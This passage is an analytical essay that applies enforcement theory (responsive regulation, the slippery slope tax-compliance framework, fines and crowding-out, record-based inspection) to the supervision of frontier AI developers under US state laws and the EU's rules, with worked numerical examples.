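Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that an authority, which they called a "benign big gun", can be gentler if it has a more severe sanction in reserve. The idea came partly from Grabosky and Braithwaite's earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies. One group of agencies had enormous powers, such as the power to take over a bank or halt production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. Commentators described the broadcasting regulator's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows".

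This evidence is weak because the study could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, and because companies may either fear an agency that never uses its powers or think it timid. Braithwaite called these ideas tentative in a short paper, *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, and asked for fieldwork on how regulators gain a reputation for strength.

An authority can sometimes bluff. British water pollution inspectors, whom Keith Hawkins studied, could threaten only tiny fines, so they emphasized the humiliation of appearing in court. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would work for long in a country as litigious as the United States. It would probably also fail against large AI developers, which can afford lawyers who will find out how small the maximum fine is.

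### Public interest groups as a third party

Close cooperation carries a risk of capture, in which the authority comes to share the company's interests. The Australian study found that agencies prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. The conditions that help cooperation develop in Scholz's game also help a company win over its regulator. Frontier AI is a single industry with few companies, and Christoph says very few independent people are qualified to evaluate the models.

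Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to let a public interest group see everything the authority sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and sue if the authority does not. In workplace safety, for example, an elected union representative would accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting, and be able to bring a case the inspector declined to bring. Companies could try to capture the group as well as the authority, so groups would compete for the role. Braithwaite's online summary, *Responsive regulation*, presents such third parties as essential because without them money will capture and corrupt regulation.

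In the three states, only the attorney general can sue under the main penalty clauses. The EU's panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk, a much smaller role than Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind for outside groups. Giving such groups full access to the files would be dangerous, since the files might include model weights or tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons. A legislature could still let the groups sue over the documents that developers must publish, and let a few vetted representatives see the rest.

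### Do the assumptions hold for a handful of very large developers?

The scheme assumes that the authority and the company will keep dealing with each other. This is mostly true of frontier developers, because there are few of them, they release models often, and the states normally require a confidential risk summary every three months. But Scholz's *w* also includes the company's estimate of the chance that there will be another round. If a future dollar would otherwise be worth 80 cents, a company cooperates only if it puts that chance at 62.5 percent or more (0.5 ÷ 0.8). A developer might put it lower if it is close to bankruptcy or expects Congress to replace the state laws within the year.

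Competition is a bigger problem, because it raises the gain from a violation. If evading a flexible authority saved Scholz's factory $2 million instead of $1 million, the condition for evading once would become 2 > 2*w*, which holds for any company that values next year's money even slightly less than this year's. A few weeks' lead might be worth a great deal to a developer in a close race, so it could gain by evading once unless strict treatment also became much more costly.

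Authorities must also be able to tell cooperation from evasion. In Scholz's basic model, each side learns at the end of the year what the other did. Scholz then relaxed this assumption by letting each round last until the authority finds out. If that takes two years, *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.64 (0.8²), and after about 3.1 years it drops below 0.5 and evasion becomes the better choice. If the authority has a 10 percent chance of detecting the violation each year, the average wait is ten years.

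Regulators who cannot observe compliance directly tend to judge a company by its managers' attitude and competence and by the general state of the premises. Many OSHA inspectors told researchers that a company had at least once taken advantage of the relaxed inspections it had earned by cooperating. An AI developer could likewise be prompt and friendly while leaving a test result out of its report. The EU's approach carries a similar risk, because a company may sign the voluntary code of practice without following it. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines promise more trust to companies that sign the code and more information requests to those that don't, such as Meta.

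A small industry is easier to observe in one respect, because the regulator has fewer companies to inspect. Scholz reports that OSHA had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's milk and dairy regulator, which had a more cooperative reputation, had one for every 63. An AI regulator could assign several inspectors to each developer if it could hire them. The organisation Pour Demain, in a report cited by Christoph, found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

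The theory also depends on companies believing that the regulator would use its top sanction. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use at work would be as hard politically as taking a television station off the air. Holding back a model before its release would be easier, because nobody depends on it yet. Ayres and Braithwaite also warned that an authority that rarely uses its greatest power is vulnerable to defeat the first time it tries. Because there are so few developers, the AI Office will have few chances to establish a reputation, each against a company that can afford a long court case.

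Opening a case may have some effect well before any fine. New EU duties on large online platforms began in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph believes that platforms took the rules more seriously because of them.

A developer also deals with several authorities, whereas Scholz's factory had only one. If the developer admits a violation to the AI Office and receives mild treatment, California may still sue over the same conduct. This weakens the reward for cooperation unless the authorities coordinate.

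### Tests and critics

Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, observed that the ideals of responsive regulation drew on substantial evidence but that few people had tested the theory as a whole. They distinguished two versions of it. One is tit for tat, in which officials match the company's conduct. The other is restorative justice, which usually means discussing a wrong with the people involved and repairing the harm. A test has to distinguish them because a company might improve after a respectful conversation even if nobody had threatened it.

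In *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (2009), Mascini and Van Wijk used observation, interviews and a survey to check whether inspectors could carry out the theory. Inspectors used different styles in comparable cases, and obstacles kept them from using the most appropriate one. Companies also tended to find the inspectors more coercive than the inspectors intended, so they may experience even a mild first step as coercive. An AI regulator with a handful of cases could reduce the inconsistency by writing down what triggers each step, though that would do less to change how companies perceive the inspectors.

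In *Really Responsive Regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) complained that theories of enforcement offer much more on how officials respond to violations than on how they find them. Their example was English sea fishing, where inspectors could check only a small share of boats and landings, and the authority relied heavily on fishers' own reports of their catch. Official auditors found the number of undetected violations "impossible to determine". This is their most damaging criticism for AI, because AI authorities also depend on what companies report. Ayres and Braithwaite's evidence that mild inspectors receive more tips answers it only in part.

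Baldwin and Black also thought it wasteful to begin with advice when research shows that certain companies will ignore it, for instance because they respond more to competition than to the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite had argued that regulators cannot reliably sort companies this way, since the same company, or even the same manager, can be ruthless one month and responsible the next. That argument is weaker for frontier AI, because an authority with so few developers to supervise can study each one closely, and Baldwin and Black recommend sorting mainly where it takes little effort.

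Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, objected that later scholars had largely reduced Ayres and Braithwaite's book to the pyramid and neglected its central normative questions about regulating capitalist economies. This is a criticism of those scholars more than of the theory, but it also applies to AI law. The EU has most of the pyramid's levels of enforcement, but it gives public interest groups little of the role that was supposed to keep the authority honest.

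### When the first violation could be irreversible

Under tit for tat, the authority becomes strict only after the first violation. With a polluting factory, that delay might mean a year of extra pollution, but with a dangerous AI model there may be no second round. In the earlier example, releasing a poorly tested model carried a one in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. If five developers each do this once, the expected harm is $500 million before the authority has punished anybody. A penalty after the catastrophe would also be limited because, as Shavell points out, a company cannot pay more than it has.

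Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective when AI systems act autonomously. They write mainly about companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, but a developer that runs its own models internally has the same difficulty predicting what those models will do.

The alternative is approval before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would require it for advanced AI models. Congress took this route for drugs in 1938, when it required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The year before, more than 100 people had died after a company sold a liquid medicine that it had tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity.

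*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a certification process for AI modeled on the one for aircraft. A developer would need permission to begin training any model above a threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after the experiments showed that the model met every requirement.

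Approval makes some violations easier to see. Under the state laws, a developer can leave an alarming test out of its report and still release its model, and the report looks normal. Under an approval system, a developer that skips a required experiment gets no permission, and anyone can notice a release without permission. The developer could still falsify a result or use the model internally. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised deployment, including internal use, among its main challenges, along with writing a complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably test them.

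The system would also delay safe models. At $3.85 million a week, a 12-week review would cost the $20 billion developer about $46 million. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $100 million, and the review is worth its cost if it removes about half the risk. At one in 100,000, the expected harm is only $1 million, and the review is not worth it. The true cost could be lower because rivals would also have to wait, or higher because users would have to wait for the model.

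Defenders of the pyramid can reply that an authority need not start at the bottom. Braithwaite treats starting with persuasion as a presumption, and Baldwin and Black suggest going straight to the higher levels for potentially catastrophic risks. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who were strict when they introduced new energy efficiency requirements and became more flexible once they knew which companies were willing to comply. Their experience also partly answers another of Baldwin and Black's worries, that harsh measures damage the relationship with companies and make it hard to return to milder ones.

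The EU's rules allow enforcement to start above the lowest level, since the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases. The three state laws provide no higher level to start from. But even a strict authority can't respond to a violation until it learns of it, whereas an approval system requires the developer to come to the authority. A legislature could combine the two by requiring approval to release the most capable models and using graduated enforcement for late reports and weak documents. It would need a separate rule for internal use, which a developer can begin without publishing anything.

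## The case for trust, and whether threats weaken it

If a developer uses a model only internally, it publishes nothing about the model, so a rule on internal use works only if staff follow it when no outsider can check. Deterrence theorists expect staff to break the rule whenever they would gain from it. Ayres and Braithwaite were more hopeful, but kept a threat in reserve. Other researchers, many of them psychologists and economists who study tax, think threats explain only a small part of compliance. In their view, people obey mainly because they accept the rule and trust the authority behind it, and a clumsy threat can make them less willing to obey.

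### Obeying a rule that one accepts

The psychologist Tom Tyler distinguished two ways for an authority to gain cooperation. It can threaten punishment, or it can show that it is competent and legitimate, so that people feel obliged to follow its decisions. Tyler puts great weight on fair procedure. People notice whether officials are neutral and polite, and whether they seem trustworthy.

The economists Lars Feld and Bruno Frey described taxation as a psychological contract. Taxpayers declare their income honestly, and in return the state provides useful services and treats them as partners instead of suspects. For example, an official who finds a mistake in a tax return might phone the taxpayer to ask how it happened. The contract still allows punishment, because honest taxpayers feel cheated when others evade taxes and go unpunished.

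Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008), in *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance*, combined these ideas with deterrence in what they called the "slippery slope" framework. They drew compliance as a surface that rises with power and with trust. Power is how well taxpayers think the authority can detect and punish evasion, and trust is their belief that it is benevolent and works for the common good. Where both are low, people evade as much as they can. More power produces enforced compliance, in which people obey because evasion no longer pays, while more trust produces voluntary compliance, in which they obey because they feel they should. Both have diminishing returns, and if either is at its maximum, the other makes no difference.

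Power and trust also affect each other. Honest taxpayers who hear that the tax authority has caught serious evaders may trust it more, but they may trust it less if it keeps auditing them in an inquisitorial style. Once they distrust it, they look for ways to pay less. The authority then audits them harder, and they take this as proof that it is unfair. Kirchler and colleagues think such a spiral starts easily and is hard to reverse, because an authority loses trust faster than it gains it.

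When violations are hidden, the most useful effect of trust is that it can increase the authority's power. People who trust an authority help it, as in the framework's example of whistle-blowing about corporate tax evasion. An engineer who thinks the AI regulator is competent and fair may report an omitted test result, which raises the probability of detection without any inspection.

Kirchler and colleagues also argue that a fine that is too low can damage trust because it makes the authority look unable to control wrongdoers. A very high fine, or a fine for an honest mistake about an ambiguous law, seems unjust. An AI regulator could make both errors if it fined one developer only $1 million for hiding a dangerous test result and heavily fined another that sincerely thought its filters were "robust".

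They add that threats cannot limit legal tax avoidance, which they consider a far greater problem than illegal evasion. The nearest equivalent in AI is writing a vague safety framework. Fines cannot make a developer promise to run a test, but a developer that accepted the law's purpose might promise it anyway.

The framework is hard to refute because it allows power to either raise or lower trust. It becomes useful only if experiments can show when each happens.

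### What students in 44 countries said they would do

*Trust and Power as Determinants of Tax Compliance across 44 Nations* (Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 14,509 students imagined running a business in an invented country called Varosia. Each student read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of the country's tax authority. The authority was either transparent, helpful and trusted by citizens or none of these things, and it was either well funded and good at catching evaders or poorly funded and ineffective. The students then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 9.

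Adding up the coefficients in the study's statistical model gives these estimates for a man of average age. Women's answers were slightly more compliant.

| | Low trust, low power | Low trust, high power | High trust, low power | High trust, high power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to pay | 4.9 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Voluntary compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Enforced compliance | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
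| Willingness to evade | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The main predictions held. Trust raised voluntary compliance, power raised enforced compliance, and students were most willing to pay when both were high. When trust was low, power weakened voluntary compliance, but only by 0.26 points, and the effect was statistically significant in just 13 countries. When trust was high, power raised it by 0.22 points. Students also trusted a helpful authority about one point more if it was good at catching evaders. Threats therefore seem to do some harm when people already distrust the authority, though even then power raised the overall intention to pay by 1.6 points.

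The last row of the table is the most relevant to hidden violations. It covers five concrete situations, such as a customer who pays in cash and doesn't ask for an invoice. Trust and power together raised the general intention to pay by 2.7 points but lowered the willingness to evade in these situations by only about 1 point. Compared with an authority that had neither, trust alone lowered that willingness by 0.56 points and power alone by 0.27. Perhaps people don't much fear a powerful authority if they think it will never find out about the cash.

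These are all stated intentions, from people with an average age of 21 who had probably paid little tax. The descriptions also said outright whether citizens trusted the authority, which may have suggested the expected answer. *Testing the “slippery slope framework” among self-employed taxpayers* (Kogler, Muehlbacher and Kirchler, 2015) surveyed 476 people with more experience of tax. Those who saw the procedures and the distribution of the tax burden as fair were more inclined to comply voluntarily. But a survey like this can't show whether perceived fairness makes people more honest or whether honest people are more likely to see the tax office as fair.

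### A tax that nobody enforced

Actual tax payments are better evidence than intentions, but a taxpayer who looks honest may just have had no chance to hide anything, because employers and banks report a lot of income directly to the authorities. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) studies a tax without this problem. Members of the Protestant church in part of Bavaria owe a local tax of €5 to €100 a year, depending on income, and work out the amount themselves. The church had the right to check their payments against state tax records but had never used it. The researchers obtained those records, so they knew what each person owed.

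Among Bavarian church members who received the church's usual letter in 2012, 20.9 percent paid at least what they owed. Of the rest, 92 percent paid nothing. More than half of those who paid in full paid exactly what they owed, although the church welcomed larger sums. The researchers attributed this to a sense of duty to obey the law, since people who simply wanted to help the church would have had no reason to stop at that exact figure. The results fit the model in *The slippery slope framework on tax compliance* (Prinz, Muehlbacher and Kirchler, 2014), a formal version of the framework which assumes that some taxpayers are compliance-minded and others, like most of these church members, are evasion-minded.

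The church also sent randomly chosen members one of 12 new letters. Some said it would audit 10, 20 or 50 percent of people. Compared with a letter ruling out audits, these threats lowered the odds of evading, as opposed to paying the exact amount, by about 24 percent. They made people who had evaded the year before almost 30 percent more likely to increase their payment, but did not significantly change the behaviour of those who had paid in full. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) concluded in the journal version, *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, that there was no crowding-out, in which an outside incentive displaces a person's own motive.

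The result only partly supports deterrence theory, because a 50 percent chance of an audit had about the same effect as a 10 percent chance. Members seem to have reacted to being told they might be audited and largely ignored the stated probability. Clarity also had a large effect. A shorter letter that made no threat and put the legal duty and the deadline on its first page made earlier evaders about 65 percent more likely to increase their payment than the usual letter did. Moral appeals had little effect.

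Rewards worked badly on the people who most needed to change. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, reports that some letters offered taxpayers a chance to win a cash prize or be thanked publicly in a newspaper. People who had previously evaded the tax became 16 percent less likely to increase their payment, while previous donors gave more. The researchers suspected that a reward makes a compulsory tax seem optional.

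This experiment is strong evidence that a threat doesn't have to destroy a sense of duty, but tax evasion is easier for an audit to detect than violations of AI safety rules. If the church had audited someone, the state's records would have shown exactly what that person owed. An auditor at an AI company might not discover that a test had been skipped, so announcing an audit would be a weaker threat.

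### When a fine lowers compliance

The best-known evidence for crowding-out comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how many parents collected their children late over 20 weeks. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They abolished it in the seventeenth week.

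| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Many readers concluded that parents stopped feeling guilty because they were now paying for the extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini also emphasised another explanation. The original contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, and some may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. Parents tested this by coming late more often over the next few weeks, and they had no reason to stop when the fine ended.

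If fines remove guilt, an AI regulator should be wary of fining at all. If people instead infer from a small fine that the authority has nothing worse to impose, the remedy is a credible harsher sanction above it, as in the enforcement pyramid. California's law resembles the day-care notice because developers can see that the most they can lose under its penalty clause is $1 million per violation.

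Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres and found the same pattern. This time they had data on each family, and lateness rose most in families that had often been late before the fine. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described a similar situation in an online survey, and respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine. This weakens the original finding only a little, because the survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and people may not foresee how a fine will change their attitude.

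A rule that an authority announces but does not enforce can also weaken people's own motives. In *Do Norms on Contribution Behavior Affect Intrinsic Motivation?*, Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke (2016) worked with a Catholic church district in Bavaria to send letters to almost 40,000 members. The district had always collected its levy as a donation, although the levy is legally a tax. When a letter explained that the levy was a tax but that the church still treated it as voluntary, the least committed previous givers became about 19 percent less likely to pay. Regular givers did not react. A letter that called the levy compulsory did not reduce giving in either group and persuaded some people who had never paid to start. AI laws with duties that nobody checks may resemble the first letter more than the second.

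The deterrence condition from earlier can include these motives. Let *d* be the largest sum that a decision-maker would give up to obey a rule that nobody enforces. The decision-maker complies if

*qF* + *d* ≥ *g*,

where *q* is the detection probability, *F* the fine and *g* the gain from the violation. Introducing a fine adds *qF* but may reduce *d*, and it backfires if *d* falls by more than *qF*. At the day-care centres detection was certain, so *d* must have fallen by more than $2.70 for any parent whom the fine caused to come late.

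Even a large fine may add little deterrence when violations are hard to detect. If the detection probability is 5 percent, California's $1 million cap means an expected fine of at most $50,000. If the law leads managers to think of a skipped test as an ordinary business cost, and this lowers *d* by $60,000, the fine does more harm than good. At the same detection probability, the EU's ceiling allows an expected fine of $30 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, so *d* would have to fall by more than $30 million to outweigh it. Crowding-out is thus mainly an objection to small fines for violations that are hard to detect.

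The starting level of compliance matters too. Assuming parents collected each child five days a week, about 95 percent of collections at the six centres were on time before the fine, so the fine could lower punctuality far more than it could raise it. Only about 21 percent of the Protestant church members paid in full. Even if enforcement had made all of them stop, getting 27 percent of the evaders to pay in full would have made up for the loss. Nobody knows where AI developers stand between these extremes, because the relevant violations are hidden.

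### Do companies have a sense of duty?

None of these experiments tested companies. Church members gave up at most €100 of their own money to do their duty. In the earlier example, an executive who holds back a model for a week to finish a test may give up $3.85 million of the company's money and has to explain this to investors. Executives who keep doing so may lose their jobs or their lead over competitors. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic to declare models safe suggests that people in a company can be sincerely concerned about safety and still struggle to resist commercial interests.

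A company also differs from a taxpayer because several people usually know about a violation. Suppose five employees would have to keep quiet about an omitted test, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing, roughly the share of church members who paid in full. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. With two employees, it is 36 percent. The real chance could be much lower, because colleagues influence each other and managers can choose whom to tell. An employee who refuses may also resign without telling the authority or stopping the release.

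Customers can punish a hidden violation only after it becomes public, but employees who care about safety may resign as soon as they learn of it. If they are hard to replace, losing them is expensive, which gives the company a financial reason to behave well that does not depend on the regulator. This reason is weaker at a company that mostly hires people who care about speed.

For an AI regulator, the trust of ordinary employees may be worth more than that of executives, because employees can supply evidence of violations, while good relations with a head of policy may only make meetings more productive. A regulator that threatened junior engineers with penalties could lose informants even if the threat made their managers more careful.

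Tax authorities in several European countries have already tried to apply the idea more widely, through cooperative strategies with names such as "horizontal monitoring" (Kirchler, Kogler and Muehlbacher, 2014, *Cooperative tax compliance*). Governments have adopted these schemes because they find them appealing, but this is not evidence that companies with something to hide become more honest under them.

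### Trust as a policy for AI

In tax research, trust usually means the taxpayer's trust in the authority, while in AI policy it often means the authority's trust in the company. The two could be connected, since Feld and Frey expected people to respond well when officials treat them as trustworthy. But a company might also take advantage of the authority's trust.

California's approach is called "trust but verify", a phrase from a report on frontier AI policy that preceded SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains that the law trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. The reasoning is that AI changes quickly and developers hold much of the relevant expertise. Detailed rules might be wrong or soon out of date, but waiting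 for better evidence could leave the public exposed to serious risks. The law is meant to produce that evidence in the meantime.

Developers know more than anyone else about their models, and an official who dictated every test would probably choose some useless ones. But a developer that knows how to manage a risk may not want to spend the money to do it. Taxpayers also know their own income best, which is why tax authorities ask employers and banks for the figures. The expertise that helps a developer design safeguards also helps it describe a weak one convincingly.

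The approach therefore depends on verification, and the three state laws provide little of it apart from Illinois's audit. Singer and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state still has to decide how detailed the safety frameworks should be.

The EU offers companies the AI Office's trust as a reward for signing its voluntary Code of Practice. This reduces the office's work if signatories are more careful than other companies. But only an inspector or an insider can see whether a company does what the code requires, so careless companies may sign too.

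Critics can argue that trust without checking rewards the least careful company most. If signing halves the chance of detection from 5 to 2.5 percent, the expected penalty at the EU's ceiling falls from $30 million to $15 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue that skips a promised test. A company that runs every test saves only some paperwork, and it falls behind the careless company, which releases its model a week earlier.

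In this example, $15 million is still well above the $3.85 million gain from the early release, so the AI Office could be somewhat trusting, provided it was willing to impose fines near the ceiling. California's maximum expected penalty is only $50,000 even with no reduction in checking. California therefore has the weakest threat and relies most on trust. That could work if developers have a strong sense of duty, but the church-tax results are a reason not to assume that most do.

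### Models of trust in AI

Researchers have also used game theory to study trust in AI, though usually users' trust. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models developers who choose between safe and unsafe systems, and users who choose whether to adopt them and how often to check them. Trusting a developer means checking it less. More successful strategies spread over time. The model can end with unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, or safe systems that many people use. The last outcome requires a penalty greater than the extra cost of safety, and checking that is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally.

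In the calculations, checking by users can make safety more profitable even without a penalty. Let *b* be a developer's benefit each time a user adopts its system, *c* the extra cost of making it safe, and *v* the penalty for an unsafe one. If users never check, a safe developer earns *b* − *c* per round and an unsafe one *b* − *v*, so safety is more profitable only if *v* > *c*. If users check every time and leave once they find a system unsafe, an unsafe developer earns *b* − *v* once and then nothing. With *b* = 4, *c* = 0.5 and ten rounds, a safe developer earns 35 in total, and an unsafe one earns 4 if there is no penalty.

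Users in this model can pay to check whether a system is safe. A real user can notice that a chatbot gives bad answers, but not that its developer left an alarming weapons test result out of a report. For violations like this, real users are in much the same position as the model's users who never check, so the penalty has to deter the developer.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, added a regulator that could be strict or lenient, and had language models play all three parts. In single-round games where users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation, players based on OpenAI's GPT-4o moved towards trust and safe development, while those based on Mistral Large showed little trust. Such results may reflect the language models used more than how companies would behave.

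Both studies take the probability of punishment as given. In the first, an unsafe developer loses *v* whenever a user adopts its system, and in the second, a strict regulator always punishes an unsafe developer whose system users adopt. If the authority instead detects violations with probability *q* and imposes a fine *F*, then *v* becomes *qF*. Where users do not check, the model then reduces to the earlier deterrence condition, with the cost of safety *c* in place of the gain *g*.

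## Does escalation still work when few violations are seen?

Higher fines for repeat violations affect only a company that the authority catches more than once. If even the first detection takes many years, those fines are so far off that the company has little reason to consider them today.

### How long the higher fines take to arrive

Suppose a developer breaks the same duty every year, for instance by leaving an alarming test result out of its reports, and the authority has a 5 percent chance each year of noticing and proving it. On average, the first detection comes after 20 years (1 ÷ 0.05), the second after 40 and the third after 60. A chief executive who stays for ten years has about a 1 percent chance of seeing all three.

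Delay also makes a penalty count for less. At a discount rate *r* of 10 percent, a company treats $1.10 due in a year as worth $1 today. Let *W* be the present value of $1 that the company must pay when the authority next catches it. By the end of the year, the authority has either caught the company, which pays the dollar, or missed it, which leaves the company where it started. Therefore

*W* = (*q* + (1 − *q*)*W*) ÷ (1 + *r*), which simplifies to *W* = *q*/(*q* + *r*).

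With *q* at 5 percent, *W* is 0.05/0.15, or one third. Each further detection required multiplies a penalty's weight by one third again, so a penalty due at the third detection keeps (1/3)³, or 3.7 percent, of its weight. A $100 million fine at that point matters as much to the company as a $3.7 million fine today.

The third detection comes much sooner if the authority watches the company closely after the first. If the first detection raises the yearly chance to 50 percent, each later one takes two years on average. The third then comes after an average of 24 years, and a penalty due then keeps about 23 percent of its weight (1/3 × 0.5/0.6 × 0.5/0.6).

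The same method gives the cost of violating forever under the state fines. With a flat fine of $1 million, the company expects to pay $50,000 a year, which is worth $500,000 today ($50,000 ÷ 0.10). If every fine were $3 million, the present value would be $1.5 million. In New York and Illinois the first fine is $2 million lower and has a weight of one third, which reduces the present value by about $0.67 million, to about $0.83 million.

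| After the first detection | Average wait for the third | Cost of lifelong violation, flat $1 million fine | Cost, $1 million then $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance stays at 5% | 60 years | $0.5 million | $0.83 million |
| Yearly chance rises to 50% | 24 years | $2.0 million | $5.3 million |

Tripling the later fines therefore raises the cost of violating by two thirds, while closer scrutiny quadruples it even if the fine never rises. Neither is enough to deter the $20 billion developer in the earlier example. If an early release gained it $3.85 million a year, those gains would be worth $38.5 million today.

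These figures assume that the company never stops violating, that the law never changes, and that the chance of detection in one year doesn't depend on whether violations were detected in earlier years. They also assume that the authority imposes the maximum fine once per detection, at the end of the year. If a court counted each year's report as a separate violation, one detection could bring several fines.

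In practice a company can stop when the authority catches it. Suppose a smaller violation earns a developer $100,000 a year. The expected fine is $50,000 a year at first, so the developer starts. After one detection the expected fine rises to $150,000, so it stops and never pays the $3 million. The higher fine ends the violation, but only after an average of 20 years. It doesn't affect the decision to start, because a company that plans to stop once caught can ignore every fine after the first.

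A record can deter a first violation if a company expects to want to violate again, because getting caught the first time also raises the penalty for the next violation. *Repeat Offenders and the Theory of Deterrence* (Shavell and Polinsky, 1996) shows that harsher treatment of repeat offenders may be worthwhile for this reason.

This effect is small when the probability of detection is low. Suppose a developer is certain to commit a very profitable violation next year and is considering a minor one now. Being caught this year would add $100,000 to next year's expected fine (a 5 percent chance of paying an extra $2 million), or about $91,000 in today's money. Since the chance of being caught this year is also 5 percent, the threat of a higher fine adds only about $4,500 to this year's expected fine of $50,000. If the chance of detection were 50 percent in both years, the threat would add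 about $455,000 to an expected fine of $500,000.

### Inspecting companies by their record

Economists who study enforcement have therefore looked at varying inspections as well as fines. In record-based inspection, the authority inspects a company more or less often depending on its past compliance. Landsberger and Meilijson (1982), in *Incentive generating state dependent penalty system*, applied the idea to income tax. Winston Harrington applied it to pollution in 1988 to try to explain why many firms obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small.

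Harrington's model has two groups of firms. The authority inspects firms in the lightly watched group with probability *p*₁ and fines violators *F*₁. In the closely watched group, the inspection probability *p*₂ and the fine *F*₂ are both higher. If the authority catches a firm violating in the lightly watched group, it moves the firm to the closely watched group. A firm that passes an inspection there moves back with probability *u*. Complying costs *c* per round.

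Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, give an example. The inspection probabilities are 20 and 50 percent, the fines are 50 and 300, *u* is 0.9, and complying costs 200. A dollar in the next round is worth *w* = 0.9 today. Even in the closely watched group the expected fine is only 150, so a firm that looked one round ahead would never comply. A firm that looks further ahead has these expected total costs:

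| Strategy | Starting in the lightly watched group | Starting in the closely watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Comply only when closely watched | 599 | 877 |
| Never comply | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The cheapest strategy is to comply when closely watched. Being in that group costs the firm 277 more in the long run than being in the other (877 − 599, before rounding). Calling this difference *D*, the firm complies there if

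*c* ≤ *p*₂*F*₂ + *w* × *p*₂ × *u* × *D*.

A closely watched firm that complies avoids an expected fine of 150 and gains a chance to return to the lightly watched group, which is worth about 112. Together these exceed the compliance cost of 200. Economists call the extra pressure from that chance "leverage". With these inspection rates and fines, a closely watched firm would comply at any cost up to about 350, more than twice the expected fine.

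Leverage has no effect, however, on firms in the lightly watched group, which comply only if the cost is below *p*₁*F*₁, or 10 in this example. The firm in the table moves back and forth between the groups. In the long run it spends 69 percent of its time in the lightly watched group, and it violates whenever it is there. This is still better than spreading the same number of inspections evenly. The authority would then inspect every firm 29 percent of the time, and even with a fine of 300, the expected penalty would be 88, so no firm would spend 200 to comply.

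Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who chose whether to comply or violate with money at stake. In the version above, the students violated 89 percent of the time when lightly watched and 37 percent when closely watched, while the model predicts 100 and 0 percent. When the chance of returning to the lightly watched group after a clean inspection fell from 90 to 10 percent, violations in the closely watched group rose to 49 percent. The students responded to the prospect of lighter treatment, but less sharply than the model predicts. A company with lawyers and analysts might behave more as the model predicts, and so violate more often when lightly watched.

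Greenberg's tax scheme, in *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984), adds a group that the authority audits every year forever. Most taxpayers are in a large group with few audits. If an audit catches someone in this group cheating, they move to permanent auditing, and if it finds them honest, they move to a small group where getting caught cheating only sends them back to the large group. People in the large group therefore have a strong reason to stay honest, so nobody should end up in permanent auditing. With a fixed budget, the authority can reduce evasion as far as it likes if people's discount rate is low enough.

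Without a fine, the threat of permanent auditing can deter cheating only if the probability of detection, *q*, is at least as large as the discount rate, *r*. Permanent auditing can take away at most the gain from cheating, *g*, in every later year, which is worth *g*/*r* today. The expected loss is therefore at most *qg*/*r*, compared with an immediate gain of *g*. At a detection probability of 5 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected loss is at most half the gain. An authority could deter cheating more effectively by imposing penalties beyond forced compliance, such as delaying a developer's next model.

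### When inspections miss violations

Harrington's model assumes that inspections are always accurate. However, an inspector at an AI company might find nothing wrong in the logs the company supplied and record a clean result, even though the company had omitted a dangerous test from those logs. A system that bases supervision on past results would then supervise the company less closely.

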